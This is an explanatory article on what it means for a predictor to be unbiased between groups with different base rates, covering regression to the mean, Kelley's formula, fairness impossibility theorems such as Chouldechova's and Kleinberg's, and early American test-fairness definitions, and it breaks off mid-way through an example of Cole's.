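# What it means for a predictor to be unbiased between groups when base rates differ

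## Two meanings of "unbiased"

A predictor is any rule, test or person that uses the available information about someone to guess a fact that nobody can yet observe directly. Entrance tests are used to predict ability, risk scores to predict reoffending, and blood markers to predict disease. The fact is called the true outcome, or Y, and the guess is called the prediction. A prediction can be a number on a scale, a probability, or a yes or no. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true or, if the outcome is a quantity such as ability, the group's average. Base rates often differ between groups, such as those defined by sex, race or age.

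Whether a predictor is biased against a group depends on which people are compared. One test compares people who are alike, such as applicants of equal ability, and checks whether the groups receive the same predictions. Another compares people with the same prediction, such as applicants with equal test scores, and checks whether the groups turn out to be equally able. When base rates differ, an imperfect predictor that passes one test will generally fail the other. Two people can therefore analyze the same records correctly and disagree about which group the predictor is biased against.

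### Reading a table of predictions and outcomes

Two invented groups, A and B, sit the same test. Ability averages 100 points in A and 90 in B, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 in both. Each person's score equals their ability plus a random error that averages zero, has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to group. Within each group, abilities and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

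Suppose first that an employer cares only about a yes/no question, whether a person's ability reaches 100, and flags as able everyone who scores 100 or more. For 1,000 people from each group, the expected counts are these:

| | Score 100 or more (flagged) | Score below 100 (not flagged) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ability 100 or more | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| Group A, ability below 100 | 125 | 375 | 500 |
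| Group B, ability 100 or more | 108 | 51 | 159 |
| Group B, ability below 100 | 132 | 709 | 841 |

The conditional probability P(flagged | able) is the share of able people, those with ability of 100 or more, whom the test flags. P(able | flagged) is the share of flagged people who are able. In group B, the test flags 108 of the 159 able people, so P(flagged | able) is 68%. Of the 240 people it flags, 108 are able, so P(able | flagged) is 45%.

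Error rates are calculated within each row. The false positive rate is the share of people below 100 whom the test wrongly flags: 125 of 500 in group A (25%) and 132 of 841 in group B (16%). The false negative rate is the share of able people whom the test misses, 25% in A and 32% in B. Predictive values are calculated within each column. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are able, 75% in A and 45% in B. An able applicant from B can therefore complain that the test misses able people more often in B than in A, and the employer can reply that a flagged applicant from B is much less likely to be able than one from A.

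The test adds the same sort of error to everybody, so the gap in error rates comes from reducing the outcome to yes or no. People with the same yes/no outcome can still differ in ability. Most able members of B are only just above 100, so a small error can put their scores below it. Most of the others are so far below 100 that errors seldom bring their scores above it.

### Fixing the truth or fixing the prediction

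If we treat ability as a quantity again, we can write the two ways of reading the table as two formulas. E[ … | … ] means the average over the people who meet the condition after the bar.

- Unbiased given the truth: E[estimate | truth] = truth
- Unbiased given the prediction: E[truth | estimate] = estimate

The first is the textbook definition of an unbiased estimator. The second, applied to probabilities, is calibration. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days.

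The computer scientist Eric Neyman, in a comment on the post *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?* (2023), called the first sense "frequentist" and the second "Bayesian", which fits how the two schools of statistics work. *Conditional Calibration and the Sage Statistician* (2019) describes frequentists as judging a procedure by its behaviour over repeated samples and wanting its estimates to be approximately unbiased for their target. Bayesians start with a prior, a distribution of the values that are plausible before seeing the data, and then average over the values that remain plausible afterwards. Using either formula doesn't commit anyone to a theory of what probability is, because the labels only indicate whether ability or score is held fixed. Anyone with records of both can check the first sense by averaging the scores of everyone whose ability is 100, and the second by averaging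 the abilities of everyone who scored 100. Gelman (2008), in *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators in a debate over Bayesian methods, likewise notes that a single analysis can be both Bayesian and frequentist.

The test passes the first check because its errors average zero, so people of ability 100 average 100 on it in either group. It fails the second because people who score 100 have an average ability of 100 in group A but 95 in group B. A member of B who scores 100 is 10 points above the group's average. Ability and luck vary equally in this example, so on average each accounts for half of those 10 points.

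This is regression to the mean, which occurs even within a single group. Members of A who score 120 have an average ability of 110, and would average 110 if they sat the test again. Neyman illustrates this with a government programme of two thousand unbiased trials of health interventions, in which true quality varies as much as the noise in the trials. An intervention measured at 4 has an expected quality of 2, even though its trial was unbiased.

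A measurement that omits part of the truth but adds no noise is unbiased given the prediction, whereas one that only adds noise is unbiased given the truth. Neyman imagines a study that measures an intervention's short-term effects exactly but doesn't measure its long-term effects, which average zero. The true quality is then the measurement plus an unknown remainder, so the measurement needs no discount. But for a given true quality, the measurement tends to be too close to the average. The very best interventions, for example, tend to have good long-term effects too, which the study leaves out.

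Only a perfect measurement can be unbiased in both senses. Neyman's post ends with this as one of several questions for the reader, but Noorbaloochi and Meeden had already derived the answer in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (2015), where they describe it as well known. Write X for the estimate and Y for the truth. If X averages to Y at each value of Y, then the average of XY equals the average of Y². If Y averages to X at each value of X, then the average of XY also equals the average of X². The mean squared error is the average of X² − 2XY + Y², which is zero when both conditions hold.

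### Kelley's formula

An obvious repair is to correct the scores for luck. Measure ability and score as distances from the group's average, y and x, so that x is y plus the error, and suppose that the best guess of y is some fixed fraction β of x. (For normal distributions this is exactly right.) Neyman finds the fraction by computing the average of the product xy in two ways. Since y averages βx for a given x, the average product is β times the average of x², which is 200, because the variances of ability and error, 100 each, add up. Since the error is unrelated to ability, the average product is also simply the average of y², which is 100. So β is 100/200, or one half. In general:

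β = variance of ability ÷ variance of scores

estimate = (1 − β) × group average + β × score

Testers call β the reliability of the test. The second line is Kelley's formula, named after the psychologist Truman Kelley. β ranges from 0, when the test is pure noise and everyone is assigned the group average, to 1, when the test is perfect and the scores are unchanged.

For group A the formula gives 50 plus half the score, and for group B it gives 45 plus half the score. A score of 100 becomes an estimate of 100 in A and 95 in B. These estimates match the average true value of people with that score in each group, so the formula removes the bias in the second sense. It also reduces the mean squared error from 100 to 50.

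People whose ability is 100 score 100 on average in both groups, so their estimates average 100 in A and 95 in B. The correction therefore creates a 5-point gap between people of equal ability while removing a 5-point gap between people with equal scores. Both gaps equal (1 − β) times the difference between the group averages. The correction also changes the ranking, since a member of B who scores 108 gets an estimate of 99 and falls behind a member of A who scores 100.

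Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, counts this against Kelley's formula. In classical test theory, a score is right on average for a person of given true ability, whereas Kelley's estimate is too high on average for people below the mean and too low for people above it. Brennan adds that, in theory, an examinee has as many different estimates as subgroups they belong to. The estimate for a woman from a rural school could be pulled toward the average for women, for rural pupils or for her school, with a different result each time. A Bayesian can answer that one should use all the relevant information together. That is sound advice for reducing error, but neither it nor Kelley's formula determines which facts about a person an examiner may count as relevant.

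The same score can also imply different abilities when the groups have equal averages. Suppose both groups averaged 100 but the test was noisier for B, with errors of standard deviation 30, which would reduce its reliability in B to 0.1. A score of 120 would then imply an ability of 110 in A and only 102 in B, while a score of 80 would imply 90 in A and 98 in B. Interpreting B's scores as if they came from A would overestimate the ability of high scorers and underestimate that of low scorers, even though people of equal ability would still average the same score in both groups.

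### Equality between groups

When people ask whether a predictor is biased between groups, they usually ask for less than the two formulas demand. The predictions need not be right on average. They need only be wrong by the same amount in each group. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, write the two gaps this way:

- Gap given the truth: E[prediction | truth, group A] − E[prediction | truth, group B]
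- Gap given the prediction: E[truth | prediction, group A] − E[truth | prediction, group B]

They tie the first meaning to horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. They tie the second to the worry that two people with the same predicted risk face different true risks, which would make decisions based on the prediction less justified for one group than for the other. A decision-maker who notices such a gap also has a reason to treat the groups differently.

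The weaker demand makes a difference even for quantities. Suppose an examiner ignores group membership and pulls every score toward the two groups' combined average, which is 95 if they are equal in size. The best straight-line formula is then 95 plus five-ninths of the difference between the score and 95. People of ability 100 get an average estimate of about 97.8, which is too low by the same amount in A and B. The estimate is therefore unbiased between groups given the truth, but not given the prediction, because members of A and B with equal estimates still differ by 5 points in average ability.

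For yes/no outcomes, only the weaker demand is workable. The truth is either 1 or 0, so a score that was literally unbiased given the truth would have to average 1 among the people for whom the outcome is true. Since no probability exceeds 1, each of those people would need a score of exactly 1, and by the same reasoning everyone else would need a 0. Suppose a well-calibrated score gives half of a group an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance. The outcome comes true for half the group, and four-fifths of those people had the higher score, so their average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Falling short of 1 is not a fault in the score, but it is reasonable to ask whether the average is also 0.68 in the other group.

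Computer scientists often use stricter versions, which compare whole distributions rather than averages. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) reviews definitions of both. Separation requires the prediction to be statistically independent of group given the true outcome, and sufficiency requires the true outcome to be independent of group given the prediction. When the prediction and outcome are both yes/no, the stricter versions are equivalent to the average versions, because the average of ones and zeros determines their whole distribution. Separation then means equal error rates across groups, and sufficiency means equal predictive values. An imperfect predictor can satisfy both when the groups have the same base rate, but for yes/no outcomes, impossibility theorems show that it generally cannot when the base rates differ.

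### Overconfident and underconfident at once

The same ambiguity appears in psychological research on confidence, even when no groups are compared. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions started from the objective probability of an event, looked at the probabilities people stated, and generally found them too cautious. Those studying calibration started from the stated probability, looked at how often people were right, and generally found them overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could give either result, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which a stated probability is a true judgment plus random error.

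The earlier test can show the same thing. Suppose an examiner of group A corrects too little for luck, keeping three-quarters of each score's distance from 100 when half would be right. People of ability 120 then receive an average estimate of 115, so the estimates seem too close to 100. But people whose estimate is 115 have an average ability of 110, which makes the same estimates seem too far from 100.

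Harvey (1997) objected that those who explain overconfidence as a regression effect seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. That is a fair complaint about vocabulary, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. If random error alone can produce either pattern, then neither pattern by itself is evidence of a mental habit of exaggerating or holding back.

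### Whether unbiased estimates are worth having

An estimate can be unbiased in the textbook sense and still be absurd, although the word sounds like a minimum standard of honesty. Gelman, who thinks it unfortunate that "bias" acquired this technical meaning, gives the example of guessing a daughter's adult height from her mother's. Suppose mothers and daughters both average 160 centimetres, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5. If the mother is 170 centimetres tall, the sensible guess for her daughter is 165, halfway back to the average. That guess is biased given the truth, because daughters who are 170 centimetres tall have mothers who average only 165. To be right on average for those daughters, an estimator has to double the mother's distance from 160, so the unbiased guess for the daughter of a 170-centimetre mother is 180. Gelman calls this "a truly ridiculous estimate", and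 its typical error is twice that of the sensible one.

Gelman's example is a criticism of unbiasedness as a principle, and he says that nobody would actually make such guesses. An estimator that has to be right on average for every possible truth, including very unlikely ones, makes larger errors in ordinary cases. Demski (2015), in *Good Bias, Bad Bias*, argues that some statistical bias is rational because it lowers the expected error, and that bias is bad when it is error one could predictably correct. By that standard, Kelley's estimate is the good one in the example of the two groups, and the raw test score is faulty because anyone who knows the group averages can improve on it.

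Both arguments rest on the assumption that the aim is to minimize error using all available information. Nobody objects to this when predicting a daughter's height. But in the same article, Gelman distinguishes problems in which law or ethics forbids using some of that information. Lenders may not use racial profiling in mortgage decisions, and a teacher would not use a student's Calculus 1 marks to set the Calculus 2 grade, even though those marks may be informative. A student who has mastered Calculus 2 could reasonably object to getting a lower grade because students with the same earlier marks usually do worse.

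## Why both cannot hold when base rates differ

For yes/no outcomes, the conflict between the two senses of "unbiased" already appears in a table of counts.

### An identity from the two-by-two table

In a new example, groups C and D have 1,000 people each. The outcome is true for 500 people in C and 200 in D, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups, a predictor flags 80% of the people for whom the outcome is true and 20% of the others. The 80% is the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false negative rate.

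| | True positives | False positives | Total flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Group D, same error rates as C | 160 | 160 | 320 | 50% |
| Group D, same predictive value as C | 160 | 40 | 200 | 80% |

Although the predictor has the same error rates in both groups, its flags are correct 80% of the time in C and only 50% of the time in D. This is because D has more people whom it can flag wrongly (800 against 500) and fewer whom it can flag correctly.

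In the last row, we require the predictor to have a predictive value of 80% in D and still find 160 of the 200 true cases. It can then make only 40 false positives, so its false positive rate in D drops from 20% to 5%. The predictive values now match, but a person for whom the outcome is false is four times as likely to be flagged in C as in D.

To see why some gap is unavoidable, write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Among flagged people, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. We can also get this ratio from the error rates, because false positives make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group and true positives make up (1 − FNR) × p. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives:

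FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) presented this identity during a dispute over whether COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, is biased against Black defendants. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. The odds are 1 for group C and 1/4 for group D, which is why C's false positive rate is four times D's.

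The identity is a form of Bayes' rule, and Liang (2022) proves it from that rule line by line in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Liang also gives a medical example. A test comes back positive for 95% of people with a condition and 5% of people without it, and 1% of people have the condition. The odds of having the condition are 1 to 99 before the test. A positive result multiplies them by 19, to 19 to 99, which is a probability of 16%. In a clinic where half the patients had the condition, the probability after a positive result would be 95%.

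The derivation doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it applies to a judge's hunches as much as to software. The one exception is a predictor that never flags anyone wrongly, because its PPV is 100% and its FPR is zero whatever the base rate. Such a predictor could miss 20% of the true cases in both C and D and still have equal error rates and equal positive predictive values. But among the people it doesn't flag, the outcome would be true for 17% in C and 5% in D. Sufficiency would still fail, because it also requires equal predictive values for unflagged people.

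### Which rate gives way

The designer of a predictor can't choose the base rates, but Chouldechova describes three ways to set the other rates. One is to keep predictive values and false negative rates equal between groups and let false positive rates differ, as in the last row of the table.

Another option is to keep predictive values and false positive rates equal and let false negative rates differ, but the predictor can then miss most of the true cases in one group. At a predictive value of 80%, D cannot have a false positive rate of 20%, because its 160 false positives would require 640 true positives and D has only 200 true cases. C's rate therefore has to come down. At 5%, C has 25 false positives and only 100 true positives, so the predictor misses 400 of its 500 true cases.

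The remaining option is to equalize both error rates and let the predictive values differ. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases when a flag brings a penalty. Suppose every flag adds ten days to a defendant's time in jail. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average added time is ten days times the false positive rate, which is two days in C and half a day in D if the predictor follows the last row. The argument depends on flags being harmful. Chouldechova notes that some programmes use high scores to decide who gets help, and a false positive in those programmes may be a benefit.

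Another measure of bias is the number of flags divided by the number of true cases, which shows how harsh a predictor is towards a whole group. With equal error rates, the predictor makes 500 flags for 500 true cases in C but 320 flags for 200 true cases in D. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, proved that when base rates differ, fully achieving any one of equal error rates, equal predictive values and equal harshness rules out the other two, unless the predictor is infallible or gives everyone the same answer. The proof assumes that both kinds of error occur.

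A predictor can still satisfy parts of both criteria. The predictor in the last row has the same positive predictive value, true positive rate and harshness in D as in C. Its false positive rates differ between the groups, as does the share of unflagged people for whom the outcome is false, which is 80% in C and 95% in D.

### The theorem for scores

A predictor that gives probabilities has more room than one that only flags people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked whether such a score could meet three conditions:

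- Calibration within groups: the score is calibrated in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is false have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if perfect prediction is possible or the base rates are equal.

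The idea of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of people for whom the outcome is true and x the average score of the others. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases, since 100 people with scores of 30% include 30 true cases. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or:

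x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

For group C this is x = 1 − y, and for group D it is x = (1 − y)/4. These two lines meet only at y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

The proof uses calibration only to make each group's average score equal its base rate. A weaker condition, known as base rate tracking, is enough: the difference between average score and base rate must be the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then still gives y − x = 1, and so perfect prediction.

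When the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conflict disappears. A calibrated score can then be balanced, but it isn't always, because it can still be more informative about one group than the other. Kleinberg and colleagues show only that at least one score always meets all three conditions, the one that gives everybody the base rate. That score can't tell people apart, so they treat finding the most accurate score that meets the conditions as a separate problem.

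The theorem makes few assumptions about the data or the method. It applies whether a person or an algorithm produces the score, and the score may use group membership and randomness. It holds even if the exact probability of the outcome is known for every combination of recorded characteristics. Collecting more records of the same kind therefore cannot remove the conflict, though recording more informative characteristics can reduce it.

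Chouldechova also points out that a calibrated score may not have equal predictive values across groups once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score of 60% or more, and 400 people qualify in each of two groups. In one group, 300 people have scores of 90% and 100 have scores of 60%. In the other, 100 have scores of 90% and 300 have scores of 60%. If the scores are calibrated, so that a given score means the same thing in both groups, the predictive values are still 82.5% and 67.5%.

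### How much bias a score must have

The theorem rules out zero gaps, but it would matter much less if the gaps could be tiny. Elzayn and Goldin worked out how large they have to be. They assume that the score is globally calibrated, which means that it matches the outcomes on average when the groups are pooled, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes/no outcome, they prove that:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

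The difference in group share is the first group's share of the people for whom the outcome is true, minus its share of the people for whom it is false. Imbalance adds up the gaps in score between the groups among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration adds up their gaps in outcome among people with the same score. Each gap's weight is proportional to the number of people with that outcome or score, multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the first group's share of those people. A score that only one group receives therefore has zero weight, since it allows no comparison.

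We can check this by giving everyone in C a score of 0.5 and everyone in D a score of 0.2. The mean squared error is 0.25 in C and 0.16 in D, or 0.205 overall. C contains 500 of the 700 people for whom the outcome is true (71.4%) and 500 of the 1,300 for whom it is false (38.5%), a difference of about 0.330. The right-hand side is therefore 0.205 × 0.330, or about 0.0676.

On the left side, miscalibration is zero because the groups have no score in common. The gap given the truth is 0.3 for both true and false cases. Its weight is 0.35 × 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.0714 for the true cases and 0.65 × 0.385 × 0.615 = 0.1538 for the false cases. Multiplying 0.3 by the sum of these weights gives 0.0676 again.

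Suppose someone removes the imbalance by giving everyone in both groups a score of 0.35. The total then consists entirely of miscalibration, because the outcome rates of the two groups differ by 0.3 at the same score. The total also rises to 0.075 because the new score is less accurate.

The proof starts from the covariance between outcome and group, which measures how strongly the two go together and is 0.075 in this example. Part of this association carries over to the score because the score tracks the outcome. The rest must appear as imbalance or miscalibration. When the scores are 0.5 and 0.2, the part that carries over is only 0.0074, which leaves 0.0676. This remainder shrinks as the score tracks the outcome more accurately, and it is zero for a perfect score. If base rates are equal, the covariance itself is zero. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues therefore follows as a special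 case.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget" and conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This holds for the net total, but that total can be small even when individual gaps are large, because a gap against C at high scores can cancel a gap against D at low scores. They acknowledge this and don't argue that such offsets are ethically acceptable.

They tested the identity on four public datasets, which cover reoffending, income, credit risk and responses to a bank's marketing. They trained four kinds of model on growing numbers of characteristics, and the estimated totals closely matched the formula. Since the identity is a theorem, the close match mainly shows that sampling error and the grouping of scores into bins have little effect on the estimates.

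In a second experiment, which is more informative about practice, Elzayn and Goldin applied methods from two widely used software packages for making predictions fairer. The methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy, which made the total larger. Penalizing a model for imbalance had the same effect, and heavier penalties made miscalibration worse. On the reoffending data, a penalty aimed only at the gap among reoffenders reversed the direction of the gap among non-reoffenders.

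### Outcomes that are quantities

The conflict does not always arise when the outcome is a quantity. In Elzayn and Goldin's counterexample, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the predictor's only input is whether a person is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for everyone in the upper half and 0.25 for everyone in the lower. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, but within each half the outcome is unrelated to group.

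The predictor is unbiased between groups in both senses, even though the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3 and the predictions are far from perfect. People with the same outcome always get the same prediction, and people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups.

The counterexample works because group membership is related to the outcome only through the one fact that the predictor knows without error. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns under two conditions. One group's share must never fall (or never rise) as the outcome increases, and the average prediction must never change faster than the outcome does. The counterexample violates the second condition, since the prediction jumps by 0.5 at the midpoint while the outcome hardly changes. Kelley's estimates for the ability test meet both conditions, because A's share rises steadily with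 ability and the estimates, which are pulled toward the group averages, change more slowly than ability does. The impossibility therefore still holds under ordinary noisy measurement.

### Relaxing the criteria

A predictor that is calibrated within groups can still equalize one kind of error between them. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is possible and what must be given up. Suppose group C has the scores from the earlier example, 80% for half the group and 20% for the other half. The average score is then 0.68 for true cases and 0.32 for the others. In group D, a third of the people have a score of 60% and everyone else has 0, so the average is 0.60 for true cases and 0.10 for the others. Both groups' scores are calibrated, but true cases have a higher average score in C than in D.

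Pleiss and colleagues' method replaces the scores of a randomly chosen four-ninths of C with the base rate, 50%. The average score in C becomes 0.60 for true cases and 0.40 for everyone else. The scores remain calibrated and true cases now have the same average in both groups, but the gap between the groups' other members has widened from 0.22 to 0.30. Nobody in D has gained anything, and many people in C, chosen at random, have lost an informative score. Pleiss and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, but they prove that no other method does better on error rates if the original scores are the best available. Equalizing a second measure of error as well would again require perfect prediction.

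Sometimes a calibrated score cannot equalize even one kind of error. In the same example, no calibrated score can equalize the average scores among people for whom the outcome is false. The least informative calibrated score for D gives everyone 20%, so the average for these people in D cannot exceed 0.20, while in C it is already 0.32. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to equalize false positives in the COMPAS data. On income data, they could equalize false negatives between women and men, but the gap in false positives grew. The adjustment did little harm only on heart disease data, where they equalized a weighted total of both errors between middle-aged and older patients, because the totals were nearly equal to begin with. Where possible, it is better to collect data that improve prediction for the group with the larger errors.

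Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require calibration for the score and equal error rates for the decision based on it. In the example from the first two rows of the table, flagged people could be given a score of 80% in C and 50% in D, and unflagged people 20% in C and 5.9% in D. These scores match the actual frequencies, so they are calibrated in both groups. Flagging everyone with a score of at least 50% reproduces the original decisions, with error rates of 20% in both groups.

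This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it gives up something that each of them requires. The average scores of the true cases differ (0.68 in C and 0.41 in D), and so do the predictive values of a flag (still 80% and 50%). It is a solution only for someone who cares about calibration in scores and error rates in decisions, and not the other way round. Such scores also don't always exist. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, report that Reich and Vijaykumar give necessary and sufficient conditions for them.

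Another response is to accept small violations of the criteria. Elzayn and Goldin report that Bell and colleagues (2023) found empirically that this can make several criteria approximately compatible in practice, and that better models tend to make it easier. This fits the arithmetic, since the gap between the groups' predictive values shrinks when their base rates are closer or the predictor is more accurate. If the base rates were 50% and 45% instead of 50% and 20%, the predictor in the table would have predictive values of 80% and 77%. With the original base rates but a predictor that finds 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, they would be 95% and 83%.

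Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which says that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The two findings are compatible because what counts as "nearly" depends on the tolerance, and someone has to decide whether a gap of 3 points, or 12, is small.

### Longer checklists

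*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) argues that adding more criteria to a list does not settle whether a predictor is fair. The paper considers criteria that compare the groups' averages of some function of the data, such as the share of people with scores above 60. If the groups' data differ in any way, a predictor can pass every test on a finite list and still fail one that isn't on it. For example, a regulator who checks the shares above 50, 60 and 70 could miss a difference in the share above 55.

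The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures how far the vector extends in one direction, and is met when that distance is zero. Meeting a finite number of criteria still leaves other directions in which the vector can point, and measuring along the vector's own direction always gives an unmet criterion. Unlike the older theorems, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

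The result assumes that any difference between the groups' data violates fairness. This is a very demanding standard, since many such differences would bother nobody. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is more troubling because it shows a conflict between conditions that people have good reasons to want. Smola and Smola also note that a finite list of criteria is enough if the criteria of interest are limited in advance. For instance, ten criteria are enough to cover all weighted sums of ten characteristics.

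An infinite list, such as one that checks every possible cut-off, can certify that a score satisfies separation, sufficiency or independence, which means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score satisfies any two of these. For independence and separation, the table shows why. If the error rates are equal, the difference between the shares of C and D that get a flag is:

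difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The gap in flag rates between the groups is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 500 versus 320 flags per 1,000 people. When base rates differ, this gap can be zero only if the predictor flags true cases and other people at the same rate, which would make the predictor useless.

The same reasoning limits a technique called fair representation learning, in which engineers try to remove information about group membership from the data before anyone builds a predictor. If the remaining data satisfy both independence and separation, they contain no information about the outcome. Removing only part of the group information can preserve some information about the outcome, but the more the base rates differ, the more unfairness the engineers must accept for the same predictive power.

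### When people respond to the predictor

All these theorems take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty consider cases in which people choose the outcome, such as whether to comply with a rule, knowing how an algorithm will judge them. Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, but it has a cost that varies from person to person. A person complies if this increase, multiplied by the value of the favourable decision, is at least as large as the cost.

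An institution can then use the exception for equal base rates. It first equalizes the error rates, adding randomness to the decisions if necessary. It then changes what a favourable decision is worth in each group until both groups comply equally often, which makes the predictive values equal too. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model without discouraging compliance in either group.

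In one of the paper's examples, the cost of complying averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20%, complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision by 60 percentage points. When that decision is worth 1 to everybody, people comply if their cost is at most 0.6, so 73% of the first group and 34% of the second comply. For 73% of the second group to comply, the decision would have to be worth about 2.67 to its members.

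The method therefore replaces unequal predictive values with unequal consequences for the same decision. Penn and Patty show that unequal consequences are unavoidable when costs are systematically higher in one group, as in this example. In other cases, equal consequences can be enough. If one group has more people with very low costs and also more with very high costs, the same share of each group may fall below some cost that is zero or higher. An institution can then set a single reward that leads exactly those people to comply.

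Penn and Patty compare unequal consequences to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. But those depend on a person's own means, and a fine that depended on race would be much harder to defend. Their model also requires people to know how the algorithm will judge them while they can still change the outcome. That suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, but not defendants, who cannot undo past offences, or patients, who cannot choose a diagnosis.

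## College and job tests: rival definitions of a fair cut-off

American test researchers ran into this conflict decades before the dispute over COMPAS. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by many employers and by universities that receive federal money, and people soon asked whether entrance and job tests broke the new law. Black applicants had lower average scores than white applicants on many of these tests, so the answer depended on how bias was defined. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the definitions that researchers proposed between 1966 and 1976. Several are mathematically identical to criteria that computer scientists have introduced since 2011.

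### Five rules for selecting applicants

The rules all apply to an institution that has more applicants than places and selects people using a cut-off on a test score. The cut-off may differ between groups. Those selected are later measured on an outcome, such as college grades or a supervisor's rating, and they succeed if they reach a fixed level of it.

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first formal definition of test bias in 1968. It uses a regression line, the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the score. A test is biased if predictions from a common line are consistently too high or too low for the members of a group. In an unbiased test, people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. An institution that follows this definition selects the applicants with the highest predicted outcomes, and uses separate lines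 if the groups' lines differ. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence that predictions for Black students were biased in this sense.

Einhorn and Bass (1971) also held the prediction fixed, but looked at each applicant's chance of success instead of the predicted outcome. They built on the psychologist Robert Guion's 1966 definition of unfair discrimination, in which people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of being hired. An employer who follows Einhorn and Bass picks a minimum chance of success, say 70%, and sets each group's cut-off at the score that gives that chance. The result differs from Cleary's when the test predicts less accurately for one group. Outcomes in that group are more scattered around the prediction line, so its members need a higher predicted outcome to have a 70% chance of success.

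Robert Thorndike (1971) wanted the share of each group selected to be proportional to the share who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. This is the same as equal harshness in Miconi's theorem. The rule compares only group totals, not individual predictions or outcomes, so an institution could satisfy it by drawing lots within each group.

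Richard Darlington (1971) thought an institution should state openly how much it values selecting members of a particular group. If it considers a minority applicant with outcome Y as desirable as a majority applicant with outcome Y + k, it should subtract k from majority applicants' predicted outcomes and then select the applicants with the highest resulting scores. This gives minority applicants an explicit bonus without changing how outcomes are predicted. When k is zero, the rule is the same as Cleary's.

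In *Bias in Selection*, Cole defined a fair rule as one that gives applicants who would succeed if selected the same chance of selection in every group, which means equal true positive rates. Cole argued that the rules of Cleary and of Einhorn and Bass serve the institution, which wants as few failures as possible, but not the applicant who could succeed and wants a fair chance of getting in. The rules differ most when a test predicts poorly for one group. Under the first two rules, high scorers from that group lose places because their scores are less informative. Cole's rule requires the institution to select more of the group to reach the same share of those who would succeed, so the institution bears the burden of its poor test.

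Darlington also translated several of the definitions into correlations, which makes them easier to compare. Suppose the outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test. Under Cleary's definition, a fair test should have a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 with group membership, though Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that this translation requires normal distributions. Under Thorndike's definition, the correlation should be 0.2. Under a definition that holds the outcome fixed, it should be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The three values agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups have equal outcomes, the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues later found for risk scores. Thorndike's value lies between the other two, but Darlington doubted that a compromise would satisfy anybody.

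### One pool of applicants under each rule

Cole compared the rules on several invented pools of applicants. In Case B, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Test scores average −1 in the minority and 0 in the majority, and outcomes average −0.5 and 0. Scores and outcomes each have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome in both groups, and the same line fits both, with the predicted outcome equal to half the score. Success means an outcome above 0, so 30.85% of the minority and 50% of the majority would succeed.

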